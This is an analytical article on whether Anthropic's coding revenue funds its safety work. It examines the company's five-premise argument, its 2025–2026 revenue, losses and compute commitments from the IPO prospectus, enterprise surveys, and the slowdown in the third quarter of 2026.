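# Anthropic's coding revenue and the commercial case for staying at the frontier

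## The argument that coding revenue pays for safety work

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude language models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, including Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, now the president. In an interview for Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario Amodei said the group left because they believed two things more firmly than most of their colleagues. They believed that language models would keep improving as developers used more computing power to train them, and that computing power would not give the models good values, so somebody had to work on safety separately.

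Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. Whichever side prevails, the directors' legal duty to balance these interests does not oblige Anthropic to spend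 any given share of its income on safety.

Most of that income comes from businesses, and software development is a large part of what they buy Claude for. Some of these businesses build Claude into their own products through a paid programming interface (an API). These products include Cursor, a code editor from the startup Anysphere, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub that also offers models from other developers. In February 2025, Anthropic released its own coding agent, Claude Code, which plans, writes, runs and tests code with little supervision. Anthropic therefore now competes with some of its API customers.

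Anthropic's founders did not start with a plan to fund safety work through coding revenue. Amodei told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that they began without "any idea about how we would make money". The argument that coding revenue pays for safety work has to be pieced together from statements the company's leaders made years apart, and one step in it comes from journalists.

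### The five premises

Safety work, in what follows, is research, testing, safeguards and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The argument runs:

1. Useful safety work needs access to frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence at a given time.
2. Frontier models need compute (chips and data-centre capacity) on a scale that only large revenue or investment can buy.
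3. Coding is the market where Anthropic earns most readily.
4. Some of the money, and some of the standing that comes with being at the frontier, goes to safety work and to influence over rivals and governments.
5. The benefit outweighs the harm of speeding up AI.

Anthropic explicitly argues that safety research needs frontier access (1). *Core views on AI safety* (2023), its early statement of strategy, gives four reasons. The worst dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods, such as having a model criticise its own answers against written principles, work only on large models. Researchers need to see how well methods work as models grow. And if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will have to come from large models. A footnote adds that renting a competitor's model would not be enough, because researchers can look inside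 a model or retrain it only if their own company develops it.

These are good reasons to have a strong model, but weaker reasons to have the strongest one. The 2023 worry was about safety researchers stuck with systems "far behind the frontier", so it need not apply to a lab that is only somewhat behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and argued that an extra year or two of work before much more capable models arrive could greatly reduce the risk. If today's models leave that much research to do, a lab a year behind the leader could presumably do much of it.

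The company's leaders also state the premise about compute (2), though not all in one place. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in 2025, Amodei recalled measuring the gains from added compute on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecasting that the trend would continue up to $10 billion, a level the industry was by then approaching. He said better algorithms cut the cost of any given level of ability about fourfold a year, but spending still rose roughly tenfold a year because smarter models are worth more. Efficiency alone will therefore not keep a poorly funded lab at the frontier.

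Investors also pay for frontier models, and were doing so well before coding customers could have. *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a 2025 profile by Kantrowitz, reports that Amodei had raised nearly $20 billion by then and had told staff that money from the Gulf states would help the company stay at the frontier. Coding revenue also helps persuade investors to keep paying.

The claim that Anthropic earns most readily from coding (3) comes from journalists. The 2023 statement doesn't discuss selling to programmers, and it mentions code-writing models only as an early sign of AI speeding up AI research. Kantrowitz reports that the company focused on code because it could speed up its own model development and because coders would adopt a good tool quickly. Kahn calls coding "the gateway drug" for many customers, who then find other uses for the models. He also quotes Mike Krieger,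 then the chief product officer, on how the company picks specialised products. A product has to help with some hard aspect of general intelligence or create a "flywheel effect" that hastens progress towards superhuman AI. Claude Code met the second criterion, so Anthropic chose the product that is supposed to pay for safety work partly because it speeds up the development of the AI that the safety work is about.

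Anthropic asserts the premise about where the money goes (4) without giving a figure. Amodei says that the company has "always devoted a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising the risks. Any figure would depend on what counts as safety research. The 2023 statement sorts research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless) and "alignment science" (finding out whether those methods work). Anthropic concedes there that the training methods are often worth money, and that people in the field disagree over whether the best known of them, learning from human ratings of a model's answers, was safety research at all. The company thinks it was, but a reader who disagrees will get a much smaller total for safety spending from the same accounts.

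Anthropic has stated the premise that the benefit outweighs the harm (5) more firmly over time. In 2023 the company called the matter a "difficult trade-off" and promised to handle it with care. It could also point out that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for research, and begun deploying it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so it was not setting the pace. Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that a company that builds carefully can leave the world with less risk from AI than if the company did not exist, and that Anthropic's record supports this strategy. He also grants that being ahead "accelerates the field".

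The argument also assumes that others would build powerful AI anyway, which the list leaves out. Philipp Dubach's *Two Anthropics* (2026) puts this assumption first in its account of the founding thesis, and Amodei relies on it when he writes that holding back either deprives people of the benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers. If it is false, the world could have avoided nearly all the risk that Anthropic adds by building powerful AI.

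### The claim that safety sells

Anthropic's leaders often add that safety attracts customers, so the company's mission and commercial interests mostly align. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that many early customers were enterprises that wanted a model that did nothing unpredictable and made nothing up. He also spoke to Kahn of "synergies". Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce told Kahn that Salesforce's customers in finance and health care had pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. In a Stanford interview presented by McDowell (2026), Daniela Amodei said, "It's actually really good for business to be safe."

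The claim that safety sells is partly right, but these customers are buying reliability. Kate Jensen, an Anthropic executive who had run its sales, told Kahn that customers want to know whether the model does what you asked it to do. That overlaps with safety work but leaves a lot of it out. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei's first example to prove his company's sincerity was interpretability, the attempt to work out what is going on inside a model. The example was persuasive because the work had no commercial value for about four years. Research like that needs a subsidy, while reliability does not. If customers will pay for reliability, OpenAI and Google have every reason to supply it whether or not Anthropic exists. So the stronger the claim that safety sells, the less of the safety work depends on coding revenue in particular.

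Daniela Amodei also qualified her remark. She told her Stanford audience that the two goals were in complete agreement until recently, and that the tension now is about time. Her example was Mythos, a class of models that Anthropic had held back from general release because it feared cyberattacks, even though customers were asking for it.

### A weak version and a strong version

The argument that coding revenue pays for safety work has a weak version and a strong version. The weak version is that the revenue keeps Anthropic in business and at the frontier. The strong version is that each extra dollar of coding revenue does more for safety than for risk, and only this version is a reason to welcome revenue growth.

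A little algebra shows how far apart they are. Suppose a share *s* of an extra dollar goes to safety work, and a dollar of safety work lowers risk by *v*. The rest goes to more capable models and to selling them, and a dollar of that raises risk by *h*. Let *i* be the reduction in risk from whatever good influence the extra dollar buys over rivals and governments. The strong version then requires

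*s* × *v* + *i* > (1 − *s*) × *h*

Sales figures do not measure any of these four quantities. The weak version could be true with *s* and *i* both at zero, since a company can sell coding tools and stay at the frontier while doing nothing for safety. Anthropic is not such a company, but the possibility means that no amount of evidence about revenue can establish the strong version.

Nor would it be enough to show that Anthropic has done good on balance so far. Early dollars may have bought the access to strong models that safety researchers need. Once the researchers have it, further dollars go towards a longer lead, and a longer lead is exactly where Amodei locates the "real tension" in his strategy: more force to pull others upward, and more acceleration. The average dollar could be good and the next one bad. Mowshowitz gives some reason to worry about the next one. On his reading of the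 prospectus, the core business plan is AI that improves AI, and the company plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. (A prospectus is written for investors, and he notes that the company wants to sound as normal as possible in it.)

### Whether a leading lab pulls its rivals upward

The argument depends heavily on *i*, the influence term, because it covers the effect that a single company's choices could have beyond its own models. Amodei calls the mechanism the "Race to the Top". In his account, other companies adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, rivals match its responsible practices to compete for the talented people those practices attract, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. His main example is the responsible scaling policy, a commitment to apply stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. He said at the Council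 on Foreign Relations that Anthropic was the first to have one and that within a few months "the other companies all followed suit".

Dubach objects that to raise rivals' safety standards, Anthropic has to compete at the frontier of a technology it calls dangerous. He thinks the more it threatens rivals' revenue, the less reason they have to copy it. He also doubts the main example of rivals copying Anthropic. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework resemble Anthropic's policy, but companies under similar regulatory pressure might have written similar documents on their own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related but cruder point. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and observes that Anthropic is currently winning that race.

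Amodei has not answered Dubach by name, but his November 2026 essay contains the company's best reply. Amodei writes that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind, and that it works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead. For example, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He adds that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

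This answers the first objection better than the second. If rivals copy Anthropic because they are losing recruits to it, then a stronger Anthropic gives them more reason to copy, the reverse of what Dubach expects. Which account is right probably depends on the practice. One that takes little effort and pleases recruits should spread easily, but one that delays a product by six months may not. Amodei's own example of such a delay is the late release of the first Claude, and in that case OpenAI went ahead with ChatGPT. As for who caused the similar frameworks, the hiring story is one executive's recollection, and the order of publication fits his account and Dubach's equally well. Deciding between them would take stronger evidence, such as a rival adopting a burdensome practice that no regulator was asking for, soon after losing staff over it.

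Dubach proposes his own test, which compares how fast capabilities spread between companies with how fast safety practices do. On the evidence up to May 2026, he thought capabilities were spreading faster. The comparison is useful for judging whether the industry is getting safer, but it cannot show what the industry would have looked like without Anthropic.

### What evidence would settle each premise

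The need for frontier access (1) can be tested against the research record by identifying safety findings that could only have come from people who had a frontier model in-house. Company accounts give evidence on the cost of compute (2) and, together with market surveys, show how much of the money comes from coding (3). They don't show whether that money depends on having the best model, which has to be judged from episodes in which a rival caught up and customers had a real choice. The evidence on what Anthropic does with its money and standing (4) includes its safety spending, the releases it delayed or refused to its own disadvantage, and what rivals and governments did afterwards and why. The balance of benefit and harm (5) is the hardest to assess because it requires a comparison with a world without Anthropic. Anthropic's spending and decisions can narrow the range of plausible answers,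 but its revenue alone can hardly do so.

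## What the accounts show about revenue, coding and costs

Until October 2026, Anthropic mostly described its sales to the public as run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a recent period, usually one month, scaled up to a full year. The prospectus and an amendment filed on 2 November give recognised revenue, the amount Anthropic booked in a period under accounting rules. Before the prospectus came out, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) predicted that the gap between the two figures would probably be the most discussed line in the document.

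Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and over $5 billion by August, according to a funding announcement quoted on Hacker News by the developer Simon Willison (simonw). It had passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. But Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the prospectus, gives recognised revenue of $4.585 billion for the whole of 2025.

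Both figures are right. A run-rate of $1 billion means about $83 million a month, and a run-rate of $9 billion means about $750 million. Monthly revenue climbed from the first amount to the second over the year, so the year's total is about half the final run-rate. The run-rates are also consistent with the accounts. Subtracting the first nine months' revenue from the full year's leaves $2.04 billion for the last quarter of 2025, an annual pace of about $8.2 billion. Anthropic described its pace fairly, but a run-rate is a poor measure of how much money the company had to spend that year, which is what matters to the case for coding revenue.

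The table shows the two measures alongside the operating result (revenue minus the cost of running the business). *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) gives the losses for 2024 and 2025, relaying Reuters's reporting on a leaked draft of the prospectus. The 2024 revenue is an estimate based on Dina's figure of twelvefold growth in 2025. The February and spring 2026 run-rates come from The State of AI, and the July figure is Sacra's estimate.

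| Period | Recognised revenue | Operating result | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – | – |
| 2024 | about $380 million | −$2.98 billion | about $1 billion at year end |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | −$8.06 billion | about $9 billion at year end |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | −$1.67 billion | $14 billion in February |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | +$0.97 billion | about $47 billion in spring |
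| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.57 billion | about $65 billion in July |

Revenue for the first half of 2026 was therefore $16.3 billion, about three and a half times the total for 2025.

### How much of the revenue is coding

The prospectus does not give the share of revenue that comes from coding. Its revenue note splits sales by how customers pay. By Sacra's figures, usage-based payments brought in $26.3 billion, or 79%, in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion. Both categories include coding revenue. Cursor pays by use for Claude in its editor, while an individual developer can use Claude Code on a monthly plan.

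Most of Anthropic's revenue growth in 2025 must have come from customers who pay by use. Subscriptions of every kind brought in only $789 million that year, about 17% of revenue, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 that works through the notes to the accounts. These figures count against Willison's suspicion that a significant portion of the growth came from the $200-a-month plan.

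Anthropic put Claude Code's run-rate revenue at $500 million in September 2025, $1 billion in November and $2.5 billion in February 2026. The February figure was about 18% of the company's total run-rate of $14 billion. In late summer 2025, the share was about 10% ($500 million out of a little over $5 billion), so Claude Code was growing considerably faster than the rest of the business.

The 18% is a floor for all coding revenue because it leaves out coding companies that buy Claude through the API, such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and developers who call the API directly for programming. Some people use Claude Code for documents and data analysis, but this probably offsets the omission only slightly. The figure also dates from February. Quarterly revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than three times the first quarter's, so the coding share could have risen or fallen considerably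 since then. One reason it may have fallen is Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that Anthropic released in January 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes the company as saying that early adoption of Cowork "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point".

The prospectus also compares spending by users of Claude Enterprise, the plan for large organisations, in the third quarter of 2026. Those who did not use Claude Code spent under $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Enterprise users who did use it spent about 20 times that, or roughly $1,500 a month. Amplifying's *Claude Code* points out that this comparison is narrow, but readers have taken it as proof that coders pay for everything, and 华尔街见闻 introduces its article with the claim that business users of Claude Code spend 20 times as much as ordinary users.

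This says surprisingly little about the typical coder. Call the non-coder's average spending *A*. If the top 5% of Claude Code users spend 20*A* each, and the other 95% spend *r* each on average, then the average over all Claude Code users is

0.05 × 20*A* + 0.95 × *r* = *A* + 0.95*r*

The published figures therefore show only that the average Claude Code user spends at least as much as the average non-user. The true gap is surely wider, since *r* is not zero, but Anthropic has not published *r* or the number of Enterprise users in each group. The comparison is good evidence that some coding work uses enormous amounts of Claude, but it does not help in working out coding's share of revenue.

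The accounts only partly support the premise that coding is where Anthropic earns revenue most easily. Coding is a large business for Anthropic and was growing very fast when the company last published figures for it. But the accounts don't show that it is still the easiest source of additional revenue, and office work is now a serious candidate.

### The largest customers

Press reports in August 2025 attributed $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion revenue run-rate, or 30%, to two of its biggest customers, the coding companies Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both could send their users to a competitor's model.

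The report also allows a better estimate of coding's share of revenue for that summer. Cursor and Copilot at $1.2 billion plus Claude Code at $500 million make $1.7 billion, about a third of the $5 billion run-rate of August 2025. The sum is rough because the figures come from slightly different weeks, and it leaves out all the smaller coding companies. Even so, it is more than three times the figure for Claude Code alone. If a similar ratio held in February 2026, coding would have been more than half of revenue, but nothing published since shows whether it did.

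A year later, the draft prospectus confirmed the dependence. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of revenue in 2025, together about $1.1 billion. Dina notes that Reuters did not identify them. The amounts roughly fit Cursor and Copilot, but one report in October 2026 names SpaceX and Microsoft. Microsoft is consistent with the earlier account because it owns GitHub, which makes Copilot. SpaceX is consistent only if the report counts Cursor's purchases as SpaceX's. Otherwise, the two customers in the draft are not quite the same two as in the summer of 2025. Anthropic has not confirmed either identification.

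Anthropic's revenue has since become less concentrated. No customer passed 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together made up about 25%, roughly the share that two customers had made up the year before. By Sacra's figures, the five largest customers' share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies that it was closer to 30% in the first half. The five still paid Anthropic about $8.3 billion over the nine months, far more than all its customers together had paid in 2025. More than 11,900 customers had spent at least $100,000 each over the previous twelve months, up from some 950 a year earlier.

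Dependence on the big cloud companies, by contrast, has grown. Customers can buy Claude through the cloud marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run, and according to 华尔街见闻, the share of Anthropic's revenue from these sales rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic must be counting the final buyers as its customers, because otherwise at least one of the three marketplaces would account for more than 10% of revenue. All three cloud companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its compute and compete with it (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*).

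Marketplace sales also make Anthropic's revenue look larger than the money it keeps. According to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, Anthropic apparently books some of these sales gross, at the full price the customer pays, while OpenAI books certain cloud sales net of the cloud company's share. Comparing the two companies' reported revenue could therefore overstate how much research Anthropic can afford relative to OpenAI.

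Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this revenue to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers to an immense number of queries. If they are right, some of Anthropic's revenue comes from rivals using its models to catch up.

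### Who paid the bills

Investors funded most of Anthropic's spending in 2025. Revenue covered about 36% of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses. Compute and infrastructure alone cost $7.33 billion, three times the 2024 figure and more than its total revenue for the year.

A single funding round more than covered the shortfall. In September 2025, investors put in $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, so Anthropic sold about 7% of itself for nearly three times what its customers paid it all year. Revenue helped mainly by persuading investors. Anthropic cited its $5 billion run-rate when it announced the round, which valued the company at up to 37 times that figure. When investors put in another $65 billion in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, the multiple had fallen to 20.5, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Investors had evidently paid for much of the growth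 in advance, and some may have wanted a stake in frontier AI with or without the coding customers. The accounts don't show how much each motive mattered. They do show that a dollar of coding revenue in 2025 paid for very little compute directly, though it may have paid for a lot indirectly by helping Anthropic raise money.

(The net losses that made headlines are a poor guide to any of this. Of the $42 billion net loss for 2025, about $34 billion was an accounting charge. Some of Anthropic's financing can turn into shares, and when the company's estimated value goes up, so does the value of what it owes to the holders. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss, although no money leaves the company.)

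Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, between April and June 2026, followed by an operating loss of $567 million between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the two causes the company gives: $5 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than its multi-year deals, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The compute cost is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic needed the compute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the operating margin excluding stock-based pay and the donations fell from 19% to 15%, though the adjusted profit in dollars rose slightly.

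Anthropic's cash position is more comfortable. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after using up $2 billion in the same months of 2025. Mowshowitz even says that Anthropic "has spent very little money", since it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. That is true of the cumulative total. Investors did cover the shortfall in 2025, but Anthropic still holds most of the money they have put in.

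Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) put the base offering at 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. Some of that may have gone to existing stockholders, since the prospectus allowed them to sell some of their own shares in the offering. Investors paid more than twice as much for the stock as customers had paid for Claude in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic already covers its running costs, and it raised the money for compute.

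### The compute already on order

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from about $500 billion to almost $900 billion, partly because the company kept signing contracts and partly because the totals count different things. The September draft listed at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. After the October filing, Tomasz Tunguz of the investment firm Theory Ventures cited $637 billion of computing commitments, which Fried rounds up to "almost $650 billion", while Mowshowitz reached roughly $800 billion from the same document. Anthropic left its own total blank in that filing, then gave it as about $895.4 billion in the November amendment. That figure covers purchase commitments and leases, including short-term deals, leases not yet begun and contracts signed after the end of September. Nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure.

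Individual contracts were growing in the meantime. The commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the October filing and the amendment. The November total is the best measure of the scale of the plans because it is the company's own and the most complete. It does not show how much Anthropic would owe if the plans changed. In the September draft, about 80% of the $518 billion was in commitments that the company could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. But either side can cancel the SpaceX deal, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, on 90 days' notice.

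Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay. Many of the largest customers have no long-term contract, and most revenue depends on how much customers use Claude each month. Sacra puts Anthropic's contracted but not yet booked revenue at $13.8 billion at the end of September, about 1.5% of what the company has committed to spend. Actual income is likely to be higher, since customers who pay by use mostly keep paying. But they are bound to pay only the contracted amount, and they can leave much faster than Anthropic can end its data centre commitments.

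Anthropic has about $69.8 billion in payments due in the twelve months after September 2026. Revenue at the third-quarter rate would bring in $67.8 billion over a year, and that also has to pay employees. Anthropic is in no danger of missing those payments, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale has added to that. Later payments will be harder to meet. Some $447.5 billion falls due before 2031, an average of about $105 billion a year, and most of the rest falls due between then and 2045. To cover these payments, Anthropic will need revenue to keep growing well beyond its present level or investors to keep providing money.

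These contracts both support and complicate the argument that coding revenue pays for safety work. They are strong evidence that staying at the frontier takes more money than any charity or research grant could supply. But they also make caution more expensive, because the Google contract sets a minimum spend. In Anthropic's words, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." If Anthropic held back a model for a year because it was dangerous, and customers bought less Claude as a result, it would still owe the minimum.

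## Whether the revenue depends on having the best model

Anthropic has promised its compute suppliers far more money than its customers have promised Anthropic, so it matters a lot why those customers stay. If they stay only while Claude is the best model for coding, Anthropic cannot slow down without losing the income that pays for everything else. The company has more room to be slow or careful if they stay out of habit or because switching is inconvenient. Surveys of buyers give some evidence on this, but the periods when a rival caught up are better evidence.

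### Two surveys that disagree

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and major investor in Anthropic, produced the most widely quoted figures. For its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, it asked 150 technical decision-makers at startups and large companies how they divided their AI workloads among models. After weighting the answers by the scale of each company's applications, it estimated that Anthropic had 32% of enterprise use, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. For coding, it estimated 42% for Anthropic and 21% for OpenAI.

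That is a small sample for comparing market shares. Suppose each respondent counts once, for a single model, and Menlo drew them all at random. The 95% margin of error on the gap between two shares *p* and *q*, in a sample of size *n*, is then

1.96 × √((*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²) / *n*)

For shares of 0.32 and 0.25 and a sample of 150, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points. The 7-point overall lead is within that margin, so OpenAI could actually have been level or slightly ahead, but the 21-point coding lead is well outside it.

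The real margin could be smaller or larger. Respondents split their work among several models, so their answers vary less than all-or-nothing choices would, which shrinks the margin. Weighting by scale widens it, because a few very large users can dominate the result. If the weights left the sample only as informative as 75 equal respondents, the margin would be 17 points. The formula also doesn't account for how Menlo found its respondents. Menlo invests in Anthropic and may know more people who use Claude, and surveying more people found the same way would not fix that.

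For Menlo's next report, *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) used a better design. They worked with an outside research firm to survey 495 American decision-makers that November, and checked the results against published company finances where they could. They estimated that Anthropic had 40% of spending on models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. In coding, Anthropic had 54% and OpenAI still had 21%. On the same simple assumptions, the margin of error on the gap between two companies is about 7 points, so neither lead is likely to be due to chance. Anthropic's rise in coding from 42% to 54% is harder to interpret because the two surveys drew on different groups of companies.

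Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, found OpenAI well ahead. They disclose that their employer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI. They surveyed 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, and this sample was not random either. OpenAI took about 56% of these companies' spending on models. About 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models in production, and 44% used Anthropic's.

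Each survey favours the company its sponsor has invested in, which is a reason to be suspicious of both. But both can be right, because they measure different things in different samples. Andreessen Horowitz left out AI coding startups, and one of those, Cursor, was among Anthropic's two biggest customers. Menlo weights its results towards companies that run models on a large scale, as coding companies do. The 44% is a share of companies, so one that spends a few thousand dollars on Claude counts the same as one that spends millions.

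The surveys had consistent results for coding. Wang and colleagues found that Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, while OpenAI led in older uses such as chatbots and customer support. GitHub Copilot was still the leading coding product at the large companies surveyed, but it can run on Claude, so Anthropic earns some revenue from it too.

In Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 survey, 66% of buyers had moved to a newer model from the same supplier over the previous year, 23% had stayed with the same model, and only 11% had switched suppliers. Menlo concluded that buyers rarely leave, and that they change models for performance rather than price. But Wang and colleagues found that 81% of their companies were using or testing at least three families of models. A company like that can quickly move half its work from Claude to GPT without dropping a supplier, so customers are probably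 less settled than the 11% figure suggests.

### When GPT-5 caught up

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It matched Claude on coding tests, and OpenAI charged developers $1.25 per million input tokens (word fragments), a twelfth of the price of Claude Opus 4.1. Cursor made GPT-5 a default. Analysts warned that Anthropic could lose a good part of its revenue.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 48% in the last quarter of the year, according to the financial writer Byrne Hobart. In *Understanding Anthropic*, Hobart (2026) says coders are such good customers partly because some of the software they write with Claude calls an AI model itself, so a sale to a programmer can bring in further sales for as long as the software runs.

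The episode is good evidence that customers do not leave as soon as a rival matches Claude at a lower price. It is weaker evidence about what they would do if Claude fell behind, because Claude hardly did. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 less than two months after GPT-5 came out. Tully and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led most major tests when it was released in November, but still trailed Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real software bugs. A week later Anthropic extended its lead with Opus 4.5. They also estimate that enterprise spending on AI coding rose from $550 million to $4 billion over the year, so Anthropic could have lost work at some customers and still grown.

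PitchBook's analyst note *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) offers another explanation for the loyalty. It argues that Claude Code protects Anthropic because customers have built it into their testing and release systems and their compliance procedures. On this view, switching remains hard even after a lead on benchmarks fades, which happens within six to twelve months.

Tunguz, in posts on the Theory Ventures blog, gives a reason to doubt that integration would protect Anthropic's revenue if its models fell behind for a while. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.2% inside Claude Code and 91.1% inside Cursor. Customers evidently don't need Anthropic's own tool to get good work out of its model, and Cursor lets them change models whenever they like. The integration is real, but some of it ties customers to Cursor rather than to Anthropic.

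### Discounts and large bills

In July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis still called Anthropic the clear leader in selling AI to businesses, and expected it to invest its profits in new models that would extend the lead. By then, OpenAI was promoting its own coding agent, Codex, and the press had reported that Microsoft was cancelling Claude Code licences in favour of its own Copilot. Microsoft's decision is weak evidence about quality, since it has a product to promote, but it does show that a very large customer thought it could manage without Claude Code.

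Customers were also complaining about cost. The technology analyst Evans (2026) described finance chiefs getting "a nasty surprise" in their Claude Code bills, and reported that Uber had already spent its entire 2026 AI budget. A company in that position may cut back on Claude even if it thinks Claude is the best model.

*Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity* (Parekh, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that Rippling, which makes payroll and personnel software, had moved coding work from Anthropic to OpenAI. OpenAI also offered discounts to the coding platform Replit, the training company DataCamp and an American bank. By then, Menlo's finding that buyers choose on performance was more than a year old. These customers apparently thought performance was close enough for price to matter.

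### The slowdown in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. The percentages make the slowdown look larger than it was, because third-quarter growth is measured from a base more than twice as large. In dollars, Anthropic added $6.9 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, a drop of about a fifth.

But growth slowed more sharply within the quarter than the total suggests. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, estimated that revenue barely grew from July to September, and a rough calculation supports him. Run-rate revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, or about 18% a month, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). If July brought in a twelfth of $65 billion,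 or $5.4 billion, then the quarter's total of $17.0 billion implies growth of only 4% to 5% a month in August and September.

Mowshowitz mainly blames Anthropic's models, which he says compared poorly with rivals' in practical quality for a while. He says people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions data-retention problems with Fable, Anthropic's most capable model on general sale, and claims by others that customers use less AI in the third quarter anyway.

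Seasonality is the easiest of these to test, because a summer lull should have hurt OpenAI as well. But according to the same Financial Times report, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 35% between the start of the quarter and late August, to more than $40 billion, after it launched GPT-5.6 in July. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI sells far more to consumers than Anthropic does, but it makes seasonality unlikely to be the main cause.

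The trouble with Fable probably mattered more. Ramp, which issues business payment cards, tracks what its customers spend on AI. In July, Fable 5 accounted for 8% of their spending on Anthropic's models, against 28% for the cheaper Opus 4.8. Willison thinks Fable's price put people off. These figures cover only spending with Anthropic, so they don't measure how many customers took their work elsewhere.

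Anthropic's price cuts account for little of the slowdown. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back raises third-quarter growth from 47% to about 52%, still far below 144%.

Mowshowitz's explanation therefore fits best, provided it also accounts for price. OpenAI improved its models and cut its prices in the same months, and customers weigh quality against price. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can say how many would have switched for the better model alone.

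Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. A pickup would not prove him right, because a seasonal pattern would also produce one. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked first overall. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out about a week later and ranked second. If Mowshowitz is right about the summer, Fable's first-place ranking should help Anthropic's sales.

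### What customers pay for

The prospectus has the most direct figure on this question. In the third quarter of 2026, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models it had released within the preceding six months.

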